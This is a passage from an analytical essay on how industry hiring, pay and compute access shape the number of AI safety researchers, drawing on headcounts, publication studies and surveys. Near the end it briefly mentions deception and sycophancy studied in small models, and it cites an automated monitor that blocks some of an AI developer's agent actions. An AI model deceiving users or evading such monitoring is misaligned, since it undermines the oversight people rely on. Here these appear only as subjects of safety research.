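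Some decline would be likely even if industry had no effect on researchers' work, because firms recruit people just after their best papers, which most can't repeat. Matching movers to academics with similar records reduces this problem, though two people with equal citations may be at very different points in their careers.

### When a professor leaves

Recruitment can also affect students whom the firm never meets. In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, Gofman and Jin (2022) searched LinkedIn for AI professors at North American universities who had taken up work in industry. They found 211 who did so between 2004 and 2018, of whom 149 joined firms and 62 founded start-ups. Seventy of the 211 kept a university post. One professor left in 2004, compared with 40 in 2018. A check at four universities suggested that the search covered about 71% of AI professors, so the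 true number is probably higher.

The professors who left were influential. At universities that lost professors, those who left accounted for about 5% of the AI faculty's citations between 2005 and 2011 and almost 19% in 2018.

Gofman and Jin tested whether students at those universities went on to found fewer AI start-ups. They studied everyone who graduated from 84 universities between 2010 and 2018, including 504 people who founded an AI company. They related the number of founders in each university's graduating class to the share of its AI professors who had left in the six years before. Like difference-in-differences, this method removes permanent differences between universities and changes common to all of them.

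The departure of tenured professors four to six years before students graduated was associated with fewer graduates founding companies and less funding for their start-ups. A one-standard-deviation increase in these departures reduced the number of founders by nearly 5% and early funding by about 20%, or $1.66 million for an average start-up. Departures of untenured professors had no clear effect, and departures one to three years before graduation did not affect the number of founders.

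A professor who leaves five years before a master's student graduates has gone before that student arrives. Gofman and Jin conclude that students suffer when they never get to learn from the professor, while those who overlap with the professor for a year or two have already learned much of what they need. The effect was strongest for professors of deep learning, which was then a new technique, and for students with postgraduate degrees.

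Professors don't leave at random, which is the main weakness. A university's AI group might be in decline for some other reason, such as poor management, and lose both its professors and its ambitious students. Gofman and Jin ran several checks:

- Other software and internet start-ups by graduates of the same universities didn't decline, so a general problem at the university or in its city is an unlikely cause.
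- The number of new PhD students with prestigious AI fellowships didn't fall after departures, so the best applicants don't seem to have gone elsewhere.
- Professors whose own start-ups had raised more money didn't leave fewer student founders behind them, which they might have done if they had hired the best students.

None of these rules out a cause that is specific to AI at one university. Suppose recruiters discover that a department is good at AI and hire its professors first and its graduates later. Fewer graduates would then found companies because they had better job offers. Gofman and Jin reply that recruiters wouldn't need four to six years to notice the students, and that the effect is strongest in top-ten departments, which every recruiter already knows. Both are reasonable arguments about plausibility, but they don't replace an experiment.

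The estimated effect on funding is also hard to believe for an ordinary department. The average university in the sample had seven AI professors. Losing one tenured professor out of seven during the three-year window is a change of about four standard deviations, which the estimate translates into a fall in funding of roughly 60%. The result probably describes differences between large departments better than the loss of one person from a small one.

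Departures have continued since 2018. In a rough count, The Atlantic found at least 80 current or former professors at four leading AI firms, according to 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), a Chinese technology article. Many professors take sabbaticals to join industry and could in theory return. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expects most of his colleagues who left on sabbatical to stay in industry, according to 张's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*.

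### From AI researchers to safety researchers

Two of these mechanisms could affect the supply of safety researchers. A good paper may help firms find its author, and a professor's departure may leave later students without a supervisor. Nobody has tested either mechanism on safety researchers.

A PhD student who gets an interpretability paper into ICLR probably improves their chances of a product job, because to a recruiter at Meta the paper is evidence of the same skills as any other ICLR paper. Safety employers told MATS Research that publications mattered less to them than seeing a candidate work. If so, the paper might help the student more at a large technology firm than at a safety nonprofit, and the field's best publications would partly help its competitors find researchers to hire.

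The six firms are a poor guide to whether such a student leaves the field, because Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, which has a safety team, and OpenAI and Anthropic aren't among the six. Miserocchi and colleagues plan to use a list of firms that changes over time.

ICLR's submissions are public, so somebody could repeat the comparison using only the safety papers, but the sample would be small. The margin of error was already 4.5 percentage points either way with about 3,100 students and postdocs. With 100, it would be around 25 points, far too wide to detect an effect of 6 points. A study would have to pool many years of submissions and record which team each person joined.

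The evidence on supervisors is further removed from safety research, because Gofman and Jin counted companies, not researchers. A student may need a professor's help more to write an alignment thesis than to start a company, or may find it easier to learn from papers and online courses. Safety organisations already report a shortage of supervisors, so when a professor who trains two or three alignment students at a time leaves, the field could lose more from the missing training than from the professor's missing papers. That loss would be smaller if the professor went on to train junior researchers inside a lab.

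Some moves by professors clearly add to safety research. Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor who joined Google DeepMind, said she needed the data, computing power and budget that frontier safety research requires, according to 爱范儿. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) reports that Jacob Tsimerman, a 38-year-old mathematician at the University of Toronto, won the most prestigious prize in mathematics in July 2026 and announced minutes later that he was joining OpenAI's safety division. Few of the mathematicians he would have supervised at Toronto would have gone into alignment anyway, and he might otherwise have spent the rest of his career on number theory.

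## Headcounts and publications: how much safety research is done, and where

Counting the people who do safety research, or the papers they publish, is the most direct way to measure the combined effect of moves like Tsimerman's.

### The 2025 count

The estimate of roughly 600 FTEs comes from McAleese, who published *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* in September 2025. It still seems to be the latest count of the whole field. The exact total is 604 people at 67 active organisations. Sorting the list by type of employer gives these approximate figures:

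| Employer | FTEs in 2025 | Of whom at organisations or teams founded since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs | 90 | 5 |
| University groups | 130 | 3 |
| Government bodies | 51 | 51 |
| Other nonprofits and companies | 333 | 184 |
| Total | 604 | 243 |

Two fifths of the people on the list work for organisations that did not exist before 2023, and almost none of those organisations are labs or university groups. The largest is Britain's AI Security Institute, with 50 people, followed by METR with 31 and Goodfire with 29. The list gives only current sizes, though, so it would not show that a university group had grown from four people to ten. McAleese also used data from MATS, and would probably hear about a new nonprofit sooner than about a professor who had started to supervise alignment students.

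In 2022 McAleese estimated that about 300 people did technical safety research, so the field apparently doubled in three years, growing 26% a year. McAleese's published growth rate is lower, at 21%, and comes from a curve fitted to the years from 2010 to 2025. The model assumes that every organisation had always been its present size, so it includes 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year the company started. One reader who remembered the field in 2015 thought it had at most 30 people then, compared with about 50 in the model, and McAleese agreed that the model's figure was too high.

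Overcounting staff in the early years makes growth look slower. Under the same assumption, the organisations open in 2022 had 386 people instead of 300, and growth since then was only 16% a year. But the estimate of 300 was probably too low, because McAleese later found organisations not included in it. The true growth rate since 2022 is probably between 16% and 26% a year.

These numbers depend a lot on judgement. In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), McAleese first put both DeepMind and OpenAI at five people, then doubled both figures. A reader of the 2025 count noticed that the estimates for past years had gone up, and argued that the same pattern would make the current total too low by 50–100%, which would mean 900 to 1,200 people. McAleese replied that part of the revision came from a new assumption about organisations' sizes, which weakens the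 argument. But another reader, commenting on a copy of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, thought dozens of organisations were missing, and McAleese had never come across the ones this reader named.

The list may also overcount in places. It includes 20 people at MATS and 18 at Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, though both organisations exist largely to train or support other researchers.

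### Why counts of the labs' safety staff differ so much

In a March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated how many people at the leading AI companies work on safety. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's online summary of the column, Olson counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. Mentat also puts the number at about 200 for OpenAI and two or three for xAI, which would leave about 170 at the other two companies.

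| Company | McAleese, September 2025 | Olson, March 2026, as reported by Mentat |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 | about 200 |
| Anthropic and Google DeepMind | 70 | about 170 |
| xAI | not listed | 2 or 3 |
| Total | 85 | about 373 |

Olson's total is more than four times McAleese's. Nearly two thirds of the difference is at OpenAI, where their figures differ thirteenfold, which is too much for six months of hiring to explain.

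Most of the difference between McAleese's count of 85 and Olson's count of 373 probably comes from whom each of them included. McAleese included teams that worked full time on technical safety or interpretability and estimated their size mainly from published research. Olson's definition is unclear. Mentat points out that alignment research, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), policy, and trust and safety are different jobs. An analyst who enforces Anthropic's rules on child protection could easily be in Olson's count but would not be in McAleese's.

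McAleese's figure for OpenAI also looks too low. In 2026 the company was advertising separately for researchers in alignment science, misalignment and the monitoring of models' reasoning, and 15 people would be few for that many teams. McAleese also acknowledged that the labs might have many staff who work on safety some of the time, and that counting them could raise the total significantly.

The frontier labs' share of safety researchers depends on the definition used. On McAleese's figures, the labs employ a fairly small share, 15%. If Olson's total replaces McAleese's for the four companies and everything else stays the same, the field has about 890 people and the labs employ 42% of them, which makes them by far the largest employer.

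Safety staff are also very unevenly spread among the labs. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, publishes the *AI Safety Index* twice a year. Reviewers for a 2026 edition looked at evidence up to June 2026 and found no sign of a meaningful safety team at xAI. So an alignment researcher may well stay in the field after joining Anthropic, but probably not after joining xAI.

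### Interpretability

McAleese lists ten organisations under interpretability, with 122 people in total, about a fifth of the field. Anthropic accounts for 40 of them. McAleese gives each organisation only one category, so the 40 presumably include Anthropic's alignment scientists, while Google DeepMind's interpretability team is counted in a miscellaneous group. Of the other 82 people, 29 work at Goodfire and 15 at Transluce, a nonprofit. David Bau's university group has 12 people and Max Tegmark's has five. The rest work at Timaeus, Tilde, Guide Labs, Simplex and Decode Research, none of which has more than eight people.

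Outside Anthropic, 65 of the 82 work at organisations founded in 2023 or later. Some of these jobs exist because businesses want to buy interpretability. Goodfire sells it, so its customers and investors pay for researchers whom a university or charity would otherwise have to fund. This is a more direct form of crowding in than attracting students with high pay, because industry is demanding safety research itself. But this demand supports only research that customers value. A bank that wants to know why a model rejected a loan may have little interest in whether models can hide their intentions.

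### Papers from companies and universities

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). A language model classified 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research, a broad category that includes bias and privacy as well as alignment and interpretability.

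| | Six universities | Five companies |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and reliability papers | 795 | 383 |
| Safety share of generative AI papers, adjusted | 12% | 16% |
| All generative AI papers, adjusted | 3,578 | 1,527 |
| Citations of those papers, adjusted | 78,858 | 119,845 |
| Citations per paper | 22 | 78 |

The adjusted figures divide each paper among its authors' institutions, so if two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, the company gets credit for half the paper and half its citations.

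The universities published twice as many safety papers as the companies, but safety made up a slightly larger share of the companies' output. Moving a typical AI researcher from one of these universities to one of these companies would therefore not obviously reduce safety's share of published work. It might well reduce the total number of safety papers, since the Census and conference studies both found that people publish much less after joining firms.

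Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also each had many more citations for safety work than any of the six universities. The gap is probably even larger, because the data seem to omit an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000 citations. But citations are a poor measure of how much a paper contributes to safety. That paper's methods helped make chatbots usable, and people who build chatbots cite it whether or not they care about alignment.

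Companies concentrate on alignment and pre-release testing, while universities produce nearly all of the influential work on ethics and bias. Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with risky uses of AI. They found 53 university papers and nine company papers on medicine, and 53 and eight, respectively, on misinformation. Only 6% of the universities' papers and 4% of the companies' dealt with any of the high-risk areas they searched for.

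They blame commercial incentives and a philosophy, common among people who work on alignment, that puts most weight on catastrophic risks from the models themselves. The incentives are easiest to see in papers about accuracy, which covers hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and coding errors. The companies published 24 of these and the universities 28, so accuracy made up about twice as large a share of the companies' total output. Customers notice inaccurate answers, so this fits Aghion and colleagues' argument that firms steer researchers towards work with a commercial payoff. Companies' interest in whether models have values of their own is harder to explain by commercial incentives, and the philosophy seems a better explanation.

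A researcher's move to a company could therefore increase alignment research at the expense of work on bias or medical uses. Publications can't show whether it does, because a company that studies harm from its own product has good legal reasons to keep the results private. Strauss and colleagues also found some evidence that published AI research fell overall between 2023 and 2024. The fall was steepest at Google DeepMind, which may have been withholding work from competitors or moving its researchers onto Gemini, its commercial model.

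The sample omits much of the safety field, including METR, Redwood Research and every university outside the United States. Strauss and colleagues also did not collect papers from Meta's own website.

### The safety share of labs' own publications

Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) tried to measure whether the labs' priorities were changing. Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog since 2016, 86 from Anthropic's since 2021 and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. Finke used a Gemini model to estimate, from the titles alone, the probability that each item was about safety. An item counted as safety research if that probability rounded up to one. Finke then fitted a curve to each company's share of safety research over time.

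The share fell steadily at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from its output around 2023, and that someone who judged Anthropic and OpenAI only on recent publications might rank them equally.

This is weak evidence about how the labs divide their effort. OpenAI's 59 posts over ten years come to about six a year, and the margins of error for the three companies overlap or nearly do. A short blog post counts as much as a project that took a team a year. Commenters on *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* pointed out that Anthropic publishes many of its safety results on a separate alignment blog, which Finke had not included, so at least some of its apparent decline could come from where it posts. They also noted that Google DeepMind does a lot of work in biology and other sciences,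 which lowers its safety share even if it treats safety in language models as its competitors do.

Secrecy is the most serious problem. Labs rarely publish research that would help a competitor build a better model, but they often publish safety research. Suppose a lab completes 100 capabilities projects and publishes five, and completes ten safety projects and publishes eight. Safety makes up 9% of its projects but 62% of its publications. If the lab then publishes less of its capabilities research, safety's share of its publications rises even though its staff are doing the same work. OpenAI's upward trend could reflect a real change in priorities or just this effect.

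The same problem affects Strauss and colleagues' comparison. Universities publish most of their research, so the 12% is probably close to safety's true share of their generative AI work. The companies' 16% could be far above safety's true share of the companies' work.

### Computing power and access to models

Of the 95 notable AI models released in 2025, companies produced 87, or 91.6%, and universities produced one, according to Stanford HAI. Five were collaborations between the two, and two came from other organisations. Epoch AI chooses the notable models by hand for technical advances, historical importance or many citations, so the list isn't exhaustive. But the shift from universities to companies is too large for the selection to explain. Stanford and Tsinghua had each produced 26 notable models since 2014.

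A university can study safety without building a model, but it needs one to experiment on. This gives the labs a recruiting advantage that doesn't depend on salary, and helps explain Anca Dragan's move from Berkeley to Google DeepMind.

Money can fix part of this. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, counting research, training and serving users. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs at Google and Meta probably used less than half in total. A nonprofit with a large enough grant can rent some of the rest. Safety projects also tend to be cheaper than building models. Anthropic has said that safety research usually needs far less computing power than frontier training, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report.

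Researchers can't use a grant to buy access to a company's unreleased models or to the internals of its released ones. In 2025, developers offered 45 of the 95 notable models through an API, which returns a model's answers but keeps the model on the owner's computers. Only four of the 95 came with open-source training code, and 80 came with no training code. In 2020, these two groups were about equal in size.

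How much this matters depends on the kind of safety research:

- Theorists can work without any model.
- Researchers who test behaviour, such as whether a model will help with a cyberattack, can often use an API. They see only what the company has released, and usually only after its release.
- Interpretability researchers need a model's internal computations, which an API does not provide. They can get them from open-weight models, whose owners let anyone download the numbers that define the model. The same models allow researchers to plant a bad habit through training and then try to remove it.
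- People who want to change how a frontier model is trained, or study how it misbehaves in real use, mostly have to work for its owner or get the owner's permission.

Open-weight models are good enough for a great deal of research. Stanford HAI gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which did about as well as xAI's Grok 4 on several tests despite being nearly 90 times smaller. A university group can study the internals of a model that size, but it can't check whether its findings hold in the most capable systems, where a safety failure would matter most.

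Outside researchers lack much of the data that AI companies hold, including Anthropic's records from monitoring its AI agents. In August 2026 those agents made more than a billion decisions, and an automatic system blocked about one in 47,000 of them. Another system flags around 100,000 records a week for a closer look, and people review the 50 or so with the highest priority. Researchers would need the records to find out what these systems fail to catch. Strauss and colleagues say that outside researchers also lack users' conversations, incident reports and internal test results, and that academic partnerships with companies often require approval before publication. They found surprisingly few papers written jointly by companies and universities.

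A researcher may therefore prefer a lab to a nonprofit that pays the same. METR nearly matches the labs' salaries, but it can't give its staff a frontier model to retrain. Raising nonprofit pay would do little to stop people from leaving for this reason. Giving outsiders better access might help more. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic announced plans to let independent evaluators see internal systems and data much as its own risk assessment teams do. That would help people who check the company's safety practices, but probably not an academic with an unrelated idea about alignment.

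People who move for better access usually want it for safety research, so they are less likely to leave the field than people who move for money. The main losses to the field are that they become less independent and share less of their work with other researchers.

### Growth compared with the rest of AI

Headcount in safety research grew by 16% a year between 2022 and 2025, even on the lowest reading of McAleese's figures, while companies were competing hard for the same skills. The count predates the rise in Anthropic's maximum advertised salary to $850,000 in 2026, and nobody seems to have repeated the count since.

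AI research as a whole has probably grown faster than safety research. A reader of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* quoted an estimate that the number of machine learning papers doubles every two years (41% a year) and that OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000. The reader guessed that research on making AI more capable was growing by 30–40% a year. If it grew by 35% a year and safety research by 26%, the ratio of safety to capabilities research would fall by about a fifth in three years.

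Staff numbers exaggerate the difference in growth between AI companies and safety research. The Information reported that Anthropic grew from 85 people to 300 in 2023, and that OpenAI grew from 375 in February of that year to 770, but many of the people hired since then work in sales. The number of papers can also grow faster than the number of researchers. In Census records, the number of American AI researchers grew by only about 9% a year between 2001 and 2019, which is slower than any estimate for safety, though for an earlier period. Safety research has probably fallen behind, but the figures are too rough to show by how much.

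It is even harder to tell whether safety researchers are moving into the labs. McAleese put the combined number of safety researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind at 20 in 2022 and 45 in 2025. That is growth of 125%, compared with about 100% for the field, but reclassifying a handful of people would erase the difference. Most of the growth that McAleese could date came from new nonprofits, start-ups and the British government. The labs' lead is much clearer in citations and access to models than in their share of safety researchers.

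The field also grew too quickly between 2022 and 2025 for new PhDs to explain much of the growth. Most of the newcomers must already have had the skills or retrained from a related field. Earlier industry demand may have helped to produce those people, but it doesn't explain why they switched when they did. Possible explanations include more money for safety jobs and more worry about AI.

Headcounts may soon become a poorer measure of how much research gets done. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from general instructions while a person supervised. The estimate could be far off, because Claude itself investigated how staff had carried out about 15,000 tasks from Anthropic's internal records and judged how much the AI had contributed.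 It also isn't specific to safety research. But if AI takes on a similar share of safety work, the amount of research will depend more on computing power and less on the number of researchers. A lab could then expand its safety research without hiring anyone, and a university group with the same number of people but much less computing power would fall further behind.

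## Surveys and interviews: what researchers and hiring managers say

Surveys and interviews can show why a researcher turned down one job for another and how many posts employers failed to fill, which headcounts can't. Economists have asked scientists about their job choices since the 1990s, though mostly outside AI. In more recent interviews, people who hire safety researchers have described the difficulties they face.

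### What scientists give up to publish

Economists use the term "taste for science" for the wish to publish, choose one's own problems and win recognition from other researchers. Aghion and colleagues' theory depends on this taste. Their evidence that it affects pay came from Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (1999), a survey of biologists with PhDs who were looking for permanent research jobs.

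Firms that let their scientists publish may also hire better scientists, who would earn more anywhere. Comparing different people's salaries could therefore hide a pay discount for being allowed to publish. Stern avoided this problem by asking each biologist about every offer they had received. Of the 107 biologists, 66 had at least two research offers, and those 66 had 166 offers in total.

Across different people, offers that allowed publishing paid about 3% more, a statistically insignificant difference. But among offers made to the same person, those that allowed publishing paid about a quarter less. The average offer was a little over $60,000, so a biologist who insisted on publishing gave up roughly $15,000 a year. The discount remained when Stern controlled for share options, promotion prospects and the type of employer. It became smaller and only marginally significant when he excluded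 academic jobs.

More than 90% of the offers allowed publishing, so the result is based on only a dozen or so that didn't. Stern's other evidence is consistent with it, though. Of 53 people who ranked their offers, only 16 said that the best-paid job also gave them the most freedom to choose projects. If pay and freedom were unrelated, about 21 would have said so.

Nobody seems to have repeated this for AI. Posted salaries let us compare jobs, but not the offers one person chose between. Safety fellowships could easily collect that information by asking alumni about the offers they declined as well as the one they accepted.

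### Averages hide a wide spread

Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, studied more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates who were about to look for jobs. Over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give up publishing without extra pay, while some others would not give it up for almost any amount of money.

In a related study, *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 young life scientists for the lowest salary at which they would take a job in industry. Each person answered for two jobs that differed only in the firm's policy on publishing, and the difference between the two answers is how much they valued being able to publish. Some valued it very little, and a few seemed to regard it as a burden.

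This spread affects the earlier calculation of how many safety researchers a boom would draw away. If attachment to safety research varies in the same way as attachment to publishing, the field has a core of people whom higher industry pay would hardly move, and most of those with no attachment have already left. A boom would then draw away fewer researchers than the exponential example suggested. But publishing is only one attraction of a job, and someone who would never give it up might be willing to leave safety research and publish on computer vision.

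Candidates who rated their own ability highly, and those at top universities, put a higher price on being able to publish. They were also more expensive to hire at firms that allowed it. Letting researchers publish may therefore help a safety nonprofit attract strong candidates, but they will still be expensive to hire.

*A taste for science?* (Roach and Sauermann, 2010), an earlier survey of over 400 PhD students, found that those who preferred industry had a weaker taste for science and cared more about salary and access to resources. In AI, however, even a researcher with a very strong taste for science may choose a company for its computing power.

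### What AI researchers said they wanted

The most relevant survey of AI researchers predates ChatGPT. In *Career Preferences of AI Talent*, Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot (2020) surveyed 254 recent PhD graduates of leading American AI programmes for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Between 64% and 70% rated each of four things as extremely important in a job: opportunities for growth, professional culture, technical challenges and ownership of their research.

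Respondents rated government jobs below university and company jobs on all four measures. 31% would consider working for a government, compared with 75% for a university and 68% for a large company. The survey predates Britain's AI Security Institute, and a laboratory that tests frontier models may appeal more than the government jobs respondents had in mind.

The same CSET survey suggests that many AI researchers are open to both academia and industry. When they finished their PhDs, 80% planned on a career in American academia and 60% on one in the American private sector, so at least 40% planned on both. Americans more often considered a job's social impact, while foreign graduates more often considered salary and immigration. A foreign graduate who needs a visa may not be free to take the job they like best.

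Only 11% of the 2,325 people CSET contacted replied. The respondents resembled the whole group in gender, nationality and where they worked, but people who answer a career survey may still have unusual views about careers.

A newer survey looks less favourable to research freedom. The Emirati AI company G42, working with the news outlet Semafor, surveyed 750 AI professionals in the United States in late 2024. According to IT Brew's *What top AI talent wants* (2025), 70% rated job security as very important to their long-term satisfaction, 68% a competitive salary and 67% work–life balance. Respondents could rate everything as very important, so the ratings are weak evidence of what they would trade off. Most team leaders said a base salary between $100,000 and $249,000 would make them consider moving. Pay for OpenAI's job in monitoring models' reasoning starts at $250,000, so these team leaders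 were probably in a different job market from frontier researchers.

### Why answers and choices differ

Someone who tells a researcher that they would take half the pay to work on safety loses nothing by saying so, and may want to sound public-spirited. They may also never get an offer that lets them make that choice. Stern's biologists had real job offers, which makes his evidence better than answers to a hypothetical question, but it covers only people whom several employers wanted to hire.

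Students' preferences also change during the PhD. Roach and Sauermann surveyed 854 doctoral students at 39 American universities at the start of the PhD and again three years later. At the start, 80% were interested in an academic career, but a third of those had lost interest entirely as they neared graduation. Lab Manager's *One-Third of PhDs Lose Interest in Academic Careers* reports that a lack of academic jobs was not the reason. A first-year student's enthusiasm for alignment research may fade in the same way, whether or not they receive an industry job offer.

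Stated preferences still help predict which jobs people take. In *Academia or Industry?*, a preliminary study of more than 3,000 people with doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, Roach and Sauermann (2024) compared what they had said in graduate school with the jobs they later took. Preferences distinguished those who joined industry from those who got tenure-track posts, but ability did not. Among those who stayed in academia, ability predicted who got a tenure-track post rather than a lesser one.

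This can be reconciled with Miserocchi and colleagues' finding that six large technology firms recruited the people who published most in AI, because most scientists who enter industry don't join firms as selective as Google. Neither study measured how much anyone cared about safety.

Employers also have trouble measuring motivation. In August 2026 Axios quoted a source as saying that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried that new recruits were coming for the money instead of the mission. Anthropic reportedly pays more than any other lab. The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI's biggest salaries* says the company's interviews probe whether candidates fear the technology enough. It also lists computing power, influence and the freedom to work in their own way among the things researchers want.

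Low pay used to do some of this screening. Employers could infer that someone who accepted half the market rate at a nonprofit cared about the work, but they can infer very little about the motivation of someone who accepts $500,000 to do alignment research at a lab. *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* argues that universities and mission-driven labs should not try to compete on pay. That makes sense for employers who can offer freedom to people who value it, as many of Sauermann and Roach's respondents did. But low salaries also deter people who care about the work and have children and a mortgage in San Francisco, not only those motivated mainly by money.

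### What employers told MATS Research

MATS Research interviewed 23 people in late 2025, mostly founders, team leads, programme leads and hiring managers. They described plenty of talented juniors and too few senior people to supervise them. Organisations have no time to train anyone, so they hire people who need hardly any training, usually experienced researchers who can set their own agenda.

A bad hire hurts a safety organisation because it uses up supervisors' time. Employers therefore rely on having worked with a candidate, or on a recommendation from someone they trust. Ordinary academic references don't help much, since "every professor says their students are brilliant". This reliance on personal connections must make it harder for the field to benefit from a larger pool of ML engineers, because an excellent engineer at a bank, for example, may have all the right skills but know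 nobody whose opinion a safety organisation would trust.

Supervision was not the only limit. Some larger organisations had the capacity to grow, but their internal rules on headcount stopped them from hiring.

Frontier labs fill their implementation roles largely from their own engineers. MATS Research says that nobody can study this work outside a frontier lab, and that it takes senior software engineering skills, which people usually develop over years in industry. This puts applicants from fellowships at a disadvantage, though labs may still consider them for safety research roles if they have specific expertise, such as testing language models, or a strong commitment to the mission.

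An ordinary engineering job at a lab is therefore a route into safety work. This form of crowding in doesn't depend on which degrees students choose. When OpenAI hires 100 engineers for its products, it also gains 100 people it can later move into implementation roles. They can move back just as easily, and MATS Research gives no figures for movement in either direction.

These findings come from a small, selected group. MATS Research chose the organisations using its own knowledge of the field, and describes the result as a synthesis of impressions. It interviewed employers and funders, so the account omits unsuccessful applicants and people who left safety for product work. MATS also runs a fellowship, and some of its recommendations would make fellowships more useful to employers. These include a structured evaluation of each fellow by a mentor and a four-week work trial, which could screen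 four to five times as many candidates as a longer project.

### METR can't find enough people

Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI in 2022 and founded METR, gave a similar account to Business Insider in August 2026. She said that METR could raise the money it needed but was held back by the supply of people, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese report on the interview. METR was offering up to $503,000 a year. It had 35 staff, and Barnes said it would ideally be many times larger.

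McAleese had counted 31 people at METR a year earlier. If the two figures are comparable, METR grew by about 13% in a year when governments, companies and even religious groups were asking for its help. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, said the shortage limited how many questions the team could study, especially questions about how models reason internally. He said he would be very happy to see the whole field grow tenfold.

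An economist might reply that employers who can't find enough people are offering too little money. METR's maximum salary is well below the $850,000 at the top of Anthropic's range for interpretability roles, and METR has no shares to offer. It would surely fill more posts if it doubled its pay.

But many of the people METR hired would come from other safety teams, so METR would grow while the field might not. Barnes's claim is therefore more convincing about the field than about METR, at least in the short run. Money can also bring new people into the field, by attracting someone from a product team or paying for training, but this is slower and less certain than hiring a known alignment researcher from a nearby organisation.

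METR also turns down money from frontier AI companies and their employees to protect its independence, but it does accept computing power. This policy rules out donations from some of the richest people who care about AI safety, though Barnes's remarks suggest that METR can manage without their money.

Chris Painter, METR's president, thinks more lab employees might join METR if governments set up a clear regulatory system. One bill under discussion in the United States would require large developers to have outside safety audits. If Painter is right, some of the people METR wants are staying away partly because they doubt its findings will change anything, and a law could help its recruitment more than higher pay would.

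### A shortage of experience

Many juniors have the opposite complaint, that they are qualified but can't find a post, though the evidence for this is mostly anecdotal. One reader of MATS Research's findings asked where juniors were supposed to build their careers. Places for doctoral students are also limited, since a professor can take only a few. Zucker reports in *AI Talent Frenzy Complicates How Universities Retain, Recruit Doctoral Students* that Naomi Saphra, a computer scientist about to start as an assistant professor at Boston University, received a huge number of emails from prospective students months before the deadline.

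The two complaints are compatible if the field lacks experienced researchers. Suppose an organisation has five senior researchers who can each supervise three juniors, and 300 people apply for the 15 junior places. The director still can't find the people she needs, and the 285 rejected applicants are right to say that the field has no room for them. Doubling the budget wouldn't help either side without more supervisors.

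If a product team then hires one of the five, the organisation loses the senior researcher and three supervised posts. The damage also compounds, because some juniors would have become supervisors themselves. Suppose that training a supervisor takes five years and that one in three juniors stays in the field and becomes one. Each senior then produces one new senior every five years, so the number of seniors doubles in that time, growing by about 15% a year. If industry hires half of those who would have stayed, growth falls to about 8% a year. After 20 years, the field then has five times as many seniors as it started with, instead of 16 times as many.

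The example ignores seniors who leave or arrive from elsewhere. Arrivals could matter a great deal, because one experienced research lead from an applied ML team might make room for three juniors who are already waiting.

METR's job advertisements are consistent with a shortage of experienced researchers. Around the end of 2023, METR encouraged people to apply even if their background didn't seem a perfect fit, saying it would rather look through a larger pool. Its minimum salary for researchers has since risen by about 81%, and the maximum by only 38%. The minimum is now $285,000, so METR is probably not looking for beginners. But competition from the labs may also have raised beginners' salaries, and the advertisements don't show which happened.

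If employers are right, a larger pool of graduates would help safety research less than it appears to, because the extra juniors would have to wait for openings. Industry demand would help more when it produces experienced people who later move into safety research, and would do the most harm when it draws away someone who was supervising others.

### Which jobs AI is taking over

Employers told MATS Research that in late 2025 they mostly wanted "Iterators", who quickly run experiments on an established research agenda. Most of the technical organisations expected "Connectors", who create new lines of research, to become more valuable within two years as AI took over the daily work of running experiments.

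They already saw a difference between senior and junior engineers. Senior engineers noticed when an AI system had designed a program badly and told it what to fix. Juniors often accepted the code as it was, and somebody had to rewrite it later. On this account, AI raises the standard for new researchers because it can do the easy work.

Results from August 2026 suggest the change is arriving sooner than the two to five years employers expected, and not only for junior researchers. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues describe AI agents that worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

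The main qualification, stated in the title, is that the failures were well characterised. This let the agents try something, measure the result and try again, but only after somebody had noticed each failure and worked out how to measure it.

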